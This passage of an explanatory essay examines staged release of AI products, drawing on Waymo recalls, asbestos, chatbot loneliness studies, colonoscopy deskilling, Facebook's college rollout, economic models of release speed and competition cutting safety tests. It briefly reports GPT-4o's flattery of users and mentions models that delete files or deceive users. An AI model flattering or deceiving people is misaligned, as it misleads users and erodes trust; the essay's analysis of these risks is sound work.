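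Waymo then restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, and recalled the driving systems of 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, in Roads & Bridges, reported that this was the company's sixth recall. Service on ordinary streets continued. Waymo planned to fix the problem with a free software update that would detect construction zones and keep the cars out of them.

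Limiting where the cars could drive did much more to contain the hazard than to eliminate it. Waymo could take every car off the freeways without waiting for owners to visit a dealer, and riders could still get rides. Only a few thousand cars had the fault, compared with 2.6 million in the GM ignition recall. But the changes made after Phoenix didn't prevent the failures in the Bay Area a month later.

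Regulators may find such warnings harder to interpret at companies that publish less data. The federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could calculate crash rates for Waymo but not for Cruise or Zoox. IIHS doubts that the present system could monitor a large expansion.

### Physical borders and online ones

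Before a robotaxi company can operate in a city, it has to map the streets, bring in cars, find places to charge and clean them, and in some states apply for permits. Until it has done all that, its cars can't carry or injure anyone there. A web service can reach people almost anywhere by default, so the company has to do extra work to keep them out, and some may still get in with a VPN. Each week it delays launching in a region, it also loses customers it could already serve.

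Launching city by city doesn't stagger software updates, however. Waymo can send new driving software to cars in every city, just as OpenAI can change the model behind every chat. An update that misjudges cyclists could then affect all five service areas at once, so a robotaxi company needs to stage its updates as well as expand slowly.

An AI company could recreate some of the physical limits on how ordinary products spread by launching through local institutions. It might offer a new AI tutor only through school accounts in a few districts, chosen at random from those that volunteer, and compare them with the other volunteers after a term. Pupils in other districts couldn't get access by faking their location, though a friend could still send them the tutor's answers.

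## Harms that appear slowly or spread thinly

Comparing school districts after a term, as in the AI tutor example, can only find effects that appear within that term. For some products, the latency, or time between exposure and the appearance of harm, is decades. Other harms are diffuse, which means they affect many people too slightly for any single case to show them. A chatbot that made each of its users slightly lonelier would cause this kind of harm.

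A short stage can't reveal a harm that takes longer than the stage to appear, however many people take part. If a product harms people a year after they start using it, a 50-day stage with ten million users will end without a case. The rule of three would then wrongly put the risk below 1 in 3.3 million, because it assumes that any harm appears during the stage. If the harm takes two years to appear, a car model that sells evenly for five years will have reached 40% of its buyers when the first of them fall ill, so the maker can still protect the other 60%. A chatbot company that releases a model overnight will have exposed everybody at the start. If it releases a new model every nine weeks, it will also have replaced the original about 11 times before the harm appears.

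To find a diffuse harm, researchers have to compare groups. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily vary). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a study with random groups needs about

n = 16/d²

people in each. For a d of 0.1, which is small, that is 1,600 people. A chatbot company has far more users than that, but its logs don't record how lonely they are, so it has to ask them. Time is the harder problem. If the effect grows steadily and reaches 0.1 only after two years, it will be about 0.002 after two weeks, and the company would need answers from more than 4 million people in each group.

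### A century of asbestos

Industry has used asbestos, a mineral that resists fire and acid, since the second half of the 19th century, especially for insulation. Its fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, decades after somebody breathes them in. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust contained sharp, glass-like particles and had injured people who worked in it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, and the EU followed a year later, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

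In between, asbestos use kept growing, and it peaked in Western Europe and North America in the 1970s, according to OSHwiki, an EU reference site on workplace safety. *Asbestos as an example for the long duration for a fight* gives a rough figure of 50 to 60 years between a country's peak asbestos imports and its peak in mesothelioma cases. The EU's imports peaked in the mid-1970s, so its cases would peak between about 2025 and 2035.

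The delay also makes it harder to tell where the harm came from. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe a senior British surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 after breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a London hospital. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* notes that nobody can say exactly how many people asbestos has killed, partly because exposure outside industry is so hard to trace.

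Asbestos spread slowly, and there was plenty of time to act after the first warning, which came about 75 years before the peak. But a ban would have cost particular companies money immediately, while the deaths it prevented would have occurred decades later, among people nobody could identify in advance. The European Environment Agency sees the same imbalance in other hazards. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle* quotes a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 victims.

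The early evidence came from factories, where people breathed the most dust. Heavy users of a chatbot may likewise be the first to show a harm that develops slowly, and a company that looks only at its average user could miss it.

### Loneliness among chatbot users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of chatbots and loneliness by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or the user's choice).

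People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely they had been at the start. They also saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. These are associations, and the extra time may not have caused these differences. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose whether to chat for one minute a day or 27, and somebody having a bad month may well chat more.

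The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier, because every group had one. Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The evidence about cause is better for the features that the researchers assigned, though it still has problems. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people with a voice version finished 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than those who typed, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But people with the voices also chatted for longer, 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and adjusting for something that the assignment changed can undo some of the benefit of randomising. The differences in loneliness were also small, and the average participant spent only about two and a half hours with the chatbot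 over the whole trial, so the results are weak evidence of what a year of heavy use might do.

A far larger survey, by the polling company Gallup, questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, but it shows only an association. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. They had asked everyone only once, so they couldn't see which came first.

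Following the same people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) described the result as bad news for people who hope a chatbot will make them less lonely. The researchers also recorded major life events, because a divorce, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but it still shows only an association, since the participants chose how much to use AI and the researchers couldn't record everything that happened to them.

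National trends are worse evidence than any of these. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while Australians were using chatbots in more personal ways. Without a similar country that lacked chatbots for comparison, nobody knows whether chatbots contributed to the fall.

### Doctors who get used to AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. They compared 795 examinations from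 the three months before the software arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors later did without it.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. All the doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This too is an association, because the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised. The later group had fewer women and more sedated patients, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences, they may have missed others. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal changes as another possible explanation and reports no other study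 with direct evidence of lost skill.

A newer study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the table aren't comparable between the two countries.

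| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a modest loss of skill is possible. The researchers didn't randomise the order of the three phases, so changes in the doctors or patients over the years could also have affected the results.

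Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less observant while AI is available and recover once it is gone. If so, the loss would matter most when the software fails without warning. A study discussed in *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also found no decline over three years, but doctors may improve for other reasons in that time, which could hide a decline.

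These studies also suggest a way to detect slow harms earlier. Cancer takes years to develop, and according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces deaths from it. But doctors who find more adenomas tend to prevent more cancers, so a fall in the detection rate can give a warning within months. An AI company could look for similar early signs, for instance by testing whether programmers who rely on its model can still find a bug without it, but it would have to know beforehand which skill to test.

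### How Facebook's slow arrival helped researchers

Gradual spread can help with slow, diffuse harms even when nobody notices them at the time, because some groups get a product earlier than others and researchers can compare the groups afterwards.

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at one college after another, until it admitted the general public in September 2006. To join, students needed an email address from a college that had access. By September 2005, about 85% of students at those colleges had a profile. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a student health survey that had run since 2000. They tested whether mental health worsened more at colleges that had just received Facebook than at those still waiting. The earlier example of maths exams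 in two cities used the same method.

The platform worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which is equivalent to raising the share with depression from 25% to 27%. In a college of 1,000 students, 270 would be depressed instead of 250, and no doctor could tell which 20 were depressed because of the platform. The effect seemed to grow with time on the platform, so a comparison after two weeks would probably have missed it.

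Like a regional launch, this design also captures effects on a whole community. A student who gives up Facebook for an experiment still lives among people who use it, and may miss the parties they arrange on it.

Their result supports a causal claim only if mental health at early and late colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Eckles (2023) doubts this in *thefacebook and mental health trends*. The early colleges were places like Harvard and Duke, while the last group included many community colleges. Students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group.

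The economists replied that the first group had used Facebook longest, so leaving it out could make the average effect look too small. Both points are reasonable. The study is still much better evidence than a national trend, but Facebook's founders chose the order of the colleges, partly by prestige and partly to keep ahead of competitors. Facebook was going to open gradually anyway, because it had too few servers and wanted to stay exclusive, so a random order would have answered most of Eckles's criticism without further delay.

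The answer also came 16 years after the public got access. Part of the delay was avoidable, since the survey data ended in 2008. But Eckles quotes another economist, Scott Cunningham, who thinks the standard statistical method of a few years earlier would have shown no effect. Gradual spread left evidence that researchers could analyze once better methods existed, though it didn't protect the billions of people who joined in the meantime.

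An overnight switch like the one to GPT-6 leaves no such groups. If the new model affects students' mood over the following year, researchers will have no colleges still waiting for it to use as a comparison. They could compare users with people who avoid chatbots, but the two groups differ in many other ways. They could also compare this year with last year, but they would have the same trouble as with Australian loneliness.

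Regulatory delays, such as Meta AI's late arrival in Europe, might provide some comparisons by accident. But Braghieri and colleagues benefited from Facebook having few close substitutes at the time, whereas Europeans waiting for Meta AI could use ChatGPT.

### Comparison groups that last

Since overnight release no longer leaves a comparison group by accident, somebody has to create one.

The easiest remedy to arrange is a long-term panel, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions for years, because nobody has to go without the product. The panel has to begin before the release to provide a baseline. It also loses members. If 3% leave each month, fewer than half remain after two years, and people whose lives are going badly may be the most likely to leave. Linking members' chatbot use to their medical records, as vaccine monitors do with vaccinations, would help with this,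 but many people would object to a chatbot company knowing their diagnoses. A panel alone can show that chatbot use is associated with a harm, but not that it caused the harm.

A company could instead keep a random group of users on an older version and compare them with everyone else after a year. Because the group is random, a lasting difference would be good evidence that the newer version caused it. One per cent of a billion users is ten million people, far more than the study needs, so the company could survey a few thousand from each group. However, the older version may have the same fault, which would make the harm harder to detect. The model before the GPT-4o update, for example, was already flattering.

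The comparison group also has to stay unexposed. Suppose AI doesn't help doctors find adenomas, but makes them worse at it on the days they work without it, so that their unassisted detection rate falls from 28% to 22%. A trial comparing AI days with other days would show a gain of 6 percentage points, though no patient was better off than before the software arrived. Zhou notes that Budzyń and colleagues wondered whether this had inflated the results of earlier trials, and she thinks finding out would require looking closely at each one. Similarly, chatbot users on an old version might encounter the new one at work or through a friend.

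Delaying access by lottery suits a product that people don't have yet. A company that lacks the servers to admit everyone could choose at random who waits, instead of admitting paying customers first. If the effect depends on a whole community having the product, as Facebook's may, the lottery should be among schools or towns. The early group will always have had the product for longer, so the comparison can remain useful after everyone has access. One study that Braghieri and colleagues cite used the dates when Facebook reached different colleges to examine students' careers more than a decade later.

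Rival products greatly weaken this remedy. Suppose 90% of the early group use a chatbot and 60% of those waiting use a competitor's. The difference between the groups will be only 30% of the effect of using one, so the study will need about 11 times as many people. To detect an effect the size of Facebook's, it would need roughly 25,000 people in each group instead of 2,200.

### The ethics of making people wait

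One objection is that people in the comparison group may miss something valuable. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% without it, so a clinic that went without AI for two years could miss growths that would later become cancer. The objection is strong when earlier trials have shown an important benefit. It is weaker for a chatbot update whose long-term effects are unknown, because people in the comparison group keep a version that the company considered good enough a month earlier.

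Some improvements should reach everyone immediately. If a new model responds much better to people who are thinking of suicide, the company should add that change to the old version too. Researchers will learn less from the study because the groups will differ less, but that is a reasonable tradeoff. They can also agree in advance to end the delay if one group is clearly doing worse, using stricter statistical tests to account for checking the results repeatedly, as in a drug trial.

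Consent is less straightforward. The Polish trial switched AI on and off by date without asking patients. An ethics committee approved this, partly because colonoscopy was already routine both with and without the software. A chatbot company could argue that both its models are routine too, and companies already compare versions on users without their knowledge. But measuring loneliness or depression for a year is more intrusive than counting clicks. People should be able to refuse the questions, even if they don't choose their version.

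Making people wait for a product is also kinder than taking it away once they depend on it. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes. Some preferred it to dealing with people and would be unhappy to lose access. If a harm comes to light only after two years, a company can't simply undo the release and may have to wean people off the product.

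### Models that change before the study ends

Doctors in the Norwegian study used version 2 of the software throughout, from November 2021 to June 2025. Chatbots change much faster. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model used in the loneliness trial, from ChatGPT less than a year after Fang and colleagues published their results.

If a new model comes out every nine weeks, a two-year study of people using whichever model is current would cover about 12 models. It could measure the effect of the service as a whole, which may be more useful if the harm comes from something all the models share, such as being available at three in the morning. But if only one of the 12 models were harmful, the average effect would be a twelfth as large as that model's own effect, and the study would need 144 times as many people to detect it. The study also couldn't identify which model was responsible, because everyone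 would have switched models on the same dates.

A company could get around this by having each of 12 random groups of users skip a different model. A group would stay on its existing model for an extra nine weeks, then move to the next one with everyone else, so nobody would fall far behind. If the group that skipped the fourth model was less lonely than the others two years later, the company would have reason to suspect that the fourth model had increased loneliness. The company would have to run two models at once, but OpenAI already does this when it lets paying customers keep an older model for a while.

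Such a rotation would still compare one chatbot with another. To learn how chatbots in general affect people over many years, researchers need a group that doesn't use them yet, and such people are getting harder to find.

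## Whether learning from use favours faster or slower release

Making people wait for a product gives researchers a comparison group, but the people who wait miss its benefits. Waiting can also delay the discovery of harms that appear only when many people use the product. Economists who have studied this tradeoff for AI have reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harms.

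### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone reveals the danger. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, the industries that have switched do damage in proportion to the new technology's power, and some of them can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

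Let p be the probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so every year without one is good news and p falls:

dp/dt = −λ · p · (1 − p)

This is the logistic formula for an adoption curve with a minus sign. It doesn't depend on how many industries have switched, so people learn as much by waiting as by using the technology. The best plan is to start in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as p falls.

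In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability p that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and such a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the industries can't switch back to the old technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Most of the switching comes late. By their formula, about 3% of industries have switched after 20 years, when p has fallen to 8%, and 29% have switched after 30 years.

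If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement lengthens the wait because a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a few years' delay takes little off the total value of gains that grow that fast. This result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, a faster-improving technology should spread faster, though still gradually.

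Firms left to themselves would switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses can improve on this outcome. They also stress that nobody knows the right values for their formulas, so the 40-year figure is an example, not a recommendation.

### Learning by use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people learn about harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people who use it.

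Suppose AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, does a larger damage d. It is harmful with probability p, and people value the second period at a fraction δ of the first. If everybody adopts AI at once and drops it when harm appears, the expected value is

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b

The last term is the second period's benefit, which people get only if AI proves harmless. With b = 10, d = 40 and δ = 1, the first period alone brings an expected loss once p passes 25%. But full adoption is worthwhile over both periods until p reaches 40%, because the first period shows whether to continue. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, describes the argument for precaution as "turned on its head" in this case.

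If people can't give AI up once they adopt it, whether learning from use favours faster or slower release depends on how optimistic they were at the start. Optimists, who would have adopted it fully, should hold back a little in case they get stuck with something harmful. Pessimists, who would have refused it, may do better to allow some use and learn from the results.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", meaning anything people can discover without releasing the product. It can be cheaper, but he thinks it mostly reveals direct effects. A test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not how pupils and teachers will change their behaviour once everyone has one. He also finds that preparing for a harm can partly replace learning about it early. If better cybersecurity would limit the damage from AI-assisted attacks, there is less to gain from finding out early how bad they are.

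Gans's case for speed depends heavily on how the chance of discovery varies with the number of users. It assumes that a trial with 1% of people has a 1% chance of revealing the harm, which is far too low for many faults. In the earlier 20-case example, a 1% stage revealed the fault just as surely as a full release, but more slowly. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans himself favours small experiments over a pause in AI development.

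### A trial followed by a decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let a company sell its product to a limited number of people first. The chance that a trial with m users produces useful information is

(m/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that would guarantee it and α is between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, the first users teach the most. If α is 0.5, a trial with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of success and one with 25% has a 50% chance. When the possible harm is large and uncertain enough, the best course is a limited trial, followed by either public release or withdrawal.

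An unregulated company would run too large a trial, or skip the trial, because it counts only the harm to itself. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society.

Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the damage it does to others. That would work here if everyone agreed about the risk, but a company that is sure its product is harmless doesn't expect to pay, so the tax doesn't deter it. The government could instead charge for the expected damage in advance, but the right charge would depend on what the company privately believes, and the company could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is.

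A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it binds the company whatever the company believes. The regulator therefore first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial either approves public release or orders the company to withdraw the product.

The calculation's weakness is that it assumes the regulator judges the risk correctly. If the regulator is too fearful, it will hold back good products. Gans (2024) finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability can work well when companies know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree much about the risk. But liability can't deter damage greater than a company could pay for.

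Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is a real example of a company choosing to run a trial. The example fits only partly, because the release was mainly meant to give defenders time to prepare.

### An illustration with two periods

An example with made-up numbers shows how full release, a trial or delay can each be the best choice. If everyone uses a new AI model for one period, the benefit is 10. There is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden fault, which would do damage of either 40 or 100 in each period of full use.

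In the first period the company can release the model to everyone, try it on 10% of users or delay. In every case, tests without real users continue and have an 80% chance of finding a fault if there is one. Full release always reveals the fault by the end of the period. A trial adds its own chance of revealing it, either 90% or 10%. In the second period everyone gets the model unless the company has found a fault. If withdrawal is impossible, people who already have a faulty model keep it, and it goes on doing damage.

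If the model is fully released, withdrawal is possible and damage is 40, the first period is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. The second is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the company withdraws the model if it is faulty. The total is 10. The table gives the totals for every combination.

| Damage | Can the company withdraw the model? | Chance the trial reveals a fault | Full release | Trial | Delay | Best choice |
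|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | 90% | 10 | 8.1 | 6.8 | Full release |
| 40 | Yes | 10% | 10 | 7.1 | 6.8 | Full release |
| 40 | No | 90% | 4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | Trial |
| 40 | No | 10% | 4 | 6.6 | 6.8 | Delay |
| 100 | Yes | 90% | −2 | 6.6 | 4.4 | Trial |
| 100 | Yes | 10% | −2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | Delay |
| 100 | No | 90% | −20 | 4.9 | 4.4 | Trial |
| 100 | No | 10% | −20 | 2.3 | 4.4 | Delay |

Full release is the best choice only when the damage is moderate and the company can withdraw the model. It is better than an informative trial up to a damage of about 51, or about 30 if withdrawal is impossible. A trial that reveals little about the fault is worse than delay in three of the four cases, because it still exposes people to the fault.

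Delay does this well only because the tests are good. If they never found faults, the company would take the same risk one period later and lose that period's benefits. A trial looks good because exposing 10% of users causes only 10% of the damage. If one user could cause the whole damage of 100, the trial's expected damage would be 20 instead of 2. Delay would then be much better, even if the trial were certain to reveal the fault.

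### Which assumptions fit which harms

When a fault is quick and easy to recognise, as with CrowdStrike's crashing update, developers can learn almost everything about it from a small trial. They would learn very little more by releasing the product to everyone, so Gans's argument for speed doesn't apply.

His assumption fits better when the harm depends on many people having the product, as with Grok's image editing and chatbots in schools. But a launch in a few places can reveal many of these effects, so the argument doesn't require a release everywhere in the same week.

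Harms that are slow to appear fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption at least partly, because adding users doesn't make these harms appear sooner. But someone has to use the product while the harms develop, and their formula doesn't require that.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning, including learning about side effects that become visible only after enough time. It recommends a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A company may go slower than the cap because it has private information or wants to wait for more. The paper proves that, on average, such a cap never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had controlled the expansion itself. The proof assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion, and it doesn't establish how high the cap should be.

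The arguments for learning from use apply poorly to catastrophic misuse. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the first clear case would come too late to prevent the harm, so the knowledge has to come from tests. A delay is useful only if people spend it testing or building defences.

A release can also be only partly reversible. A company can roll back a model within a day, but that doesn't end a school's dependence on chatbots. Acemoglu and Lensman's 40-year figure concerns how a whole technology should spread through the economy, so OpenAI can't use it to decide how many weeks to test its next model.

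### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of learning from use "iterative deployment". It releases a series of increasingly capable models instead of holding them back until it has a very powerful one. In a statement thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said it used to expect AI to become world-changing at a single moment. It now expects continuous progress, in which people make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

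In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) adds that society has to understand and integrate each level of capability, which takes time. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further, and he doesn't present iterative deployment as the company's only safety strategy. He calls OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

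Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery led OpenAI to plan new tests, which is good evidence that it learns from use. Some effects of AI are also very hard to predict. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* gives the example of jobs, where prediction is hard partly because AI's strengths and weaknesses are so different from people's.

However, OpenAI can release a model that is only slightly better than the last one and still give it to a billion people within days. The argument for iterative deployment supports releasing models early and often, but it gives no reason for each release to reach everybody so quickly. If society needs time to adapt to each level of capability, as Altman argues, nine weeks between models is not much time.

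The argument also depends on how well lessons carry over from one model to the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast to develop AI, allows for safety knowledge to lose value as models become more capable. If half of it still applies after each step in capability, only an eighth applies after three. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive, which is another reason to do some of the learning later, but waiting leaves people less protected in the meantime.

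The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from released products also suits OpenAI commercially. The argument may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to ask what the company expects to learn from each release and whether it could learn the same things from fewer users.

### Who bears the cost of learning

Another objection is that the people who get hurt while everyone learns never agreed to take part. Guerreiro and colleagues separate harm to the user from harm to others. Users who understand a risk to themselves can refuse the product or pay less for it, which gives the company a reason to reduce the risk. But if a chatbot flatters people or weakens their memory without their noticing, they will pay as much as if it were harmless. People harmed by other users, such as the women in Grok's pictures, have no choice.

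Adding up benefits and damage hides how large the loss can be and who bears it. In the example where damage is 40 and the model can be withdrawn, full release has the highest expected value. But one time in five the model is faulty, and the public ends the first period 30 worse off, compared with 3 in a trial. The people harmed may not be the ones who got the benefit or who will gain from the lesson.

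Delay can also harm people who didn't agree to it, such as patients whose doctors miss growths that they would have found with AI. So the lack of consent can't be a reason to hold back every product, but it is a good reason to prefer a trial when the trial would teach nearly as much as a full release.

A company can also recruit volunteers, tell them what it is testing and compensate those it harms. But volunteers can consent only to risks to themselves, so when the likely victims are other people, the company should test without real users first.

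## How competition shortens testing and staged release

A company that spends longer testing a model, or limits it to 1% of users for 50 days, gives its rivals time to release theirs first. Even a company that believes in waiting may therefore hurry. The pressure to hurry depends on how much the company would gain by being first and how much a faulty release would harm the company itself.

### The choice two developers face

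Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally good models almost ready and are competing for customers worth 10 in total. Each can release now or finish its tests first. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one releases now, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Releasing before the tests are finished costs a developer 2 on average, in repairs, refunds and lost trust.

| | B waits | B releases at once |
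|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| A releases at once | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If company B waits, company A gets 6 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 2 by waiting. A does better by releasing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 3, although each would get 5 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

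The table leaves out the harm to users and everyone else. Including it would make two hasty releases look much worse for society, but it wouldn't change what either company does.

### When waiting pays

In this example, a company gains 3 by going first and loses 3 by falling behind. The pressure to hurry therefore disappears once the company itself loses more than 3 from a hasty release. Its loss can become that large if courts make developers pay for damage, or if customers leave after a bad release and don't come back.

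Customers who value reliability also reduce the gain from going first. A bank that tests every model for months before buying won't choose one because it came out three weeks earlier. If the first company gets only 6 of the 10 and the other gets 4, a cost of 2 is enough to make waiting the better choice for both.

These pressures work best on faults that customers notice. A slow or stupid model loses customers quickly. But the flattering version of GPT-4o got better ratings than its predecessor, and many of the people harmed by images Grok generated were not its customers.

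The damage to a company's reputation may also depend on what its rivals do. Suppose a company that cuts its tests loses 4 if it does so alone, because journalists single it out, but only 2 if its rival does the same. If the rival waits, releasing first now brings 8 − 4 = 4, which is less than the 5 from waiting. If the rival releases, waiting still brings only 2, while releasing brings 3. Each company would now wait if it trusted the other to wait, so good evidence that the other plans to wait could be enough to slow both down.

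AI companies also face this choice again every few weeks, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose, in the original table, both wait until one of them hurries, and after that both always release at once. The company that hurries gets 6 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 5 each time. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, waiting is at least as good when

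5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

which works out as δ ≥ 1/3. Most businesses care that much about their next product. But a company that expects the first developer of some very powerful AI to stay ahead for good will give later rounds little weight. Each company also has to find out that the other cut its tests, which is hard when neither publishes how long they lasted. And with five or six rivals, one impatient company can end the waiting for all of them.

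### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, after allowing months in the past. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the change. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

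OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten a test when people already know what to look for, but it helps less with abilities that testers discover by trying things for two months.

The same month, OpenAI published the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous ability. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

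A reasonable argument for the clause is that one careful company protects fewer people by withholding a dangerous ability if anyone can already get it from a rival. But the clause also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. The argument also applies much better to misuse than to faults in the model, because a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to delete files or deceive its users.

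Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, explain that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023, in a G7 code of conduct, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published one in mid-April. It didn't answer when asked whether British or American government evaluators had received the model.

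Without the missing report, outsiders couldn't check Google's test results before the public started using the model, though its absence doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. OpenAI had done something similar a few weeks earlier, publishing the report on its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to meet even these basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly.

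### Google's pace in 2026

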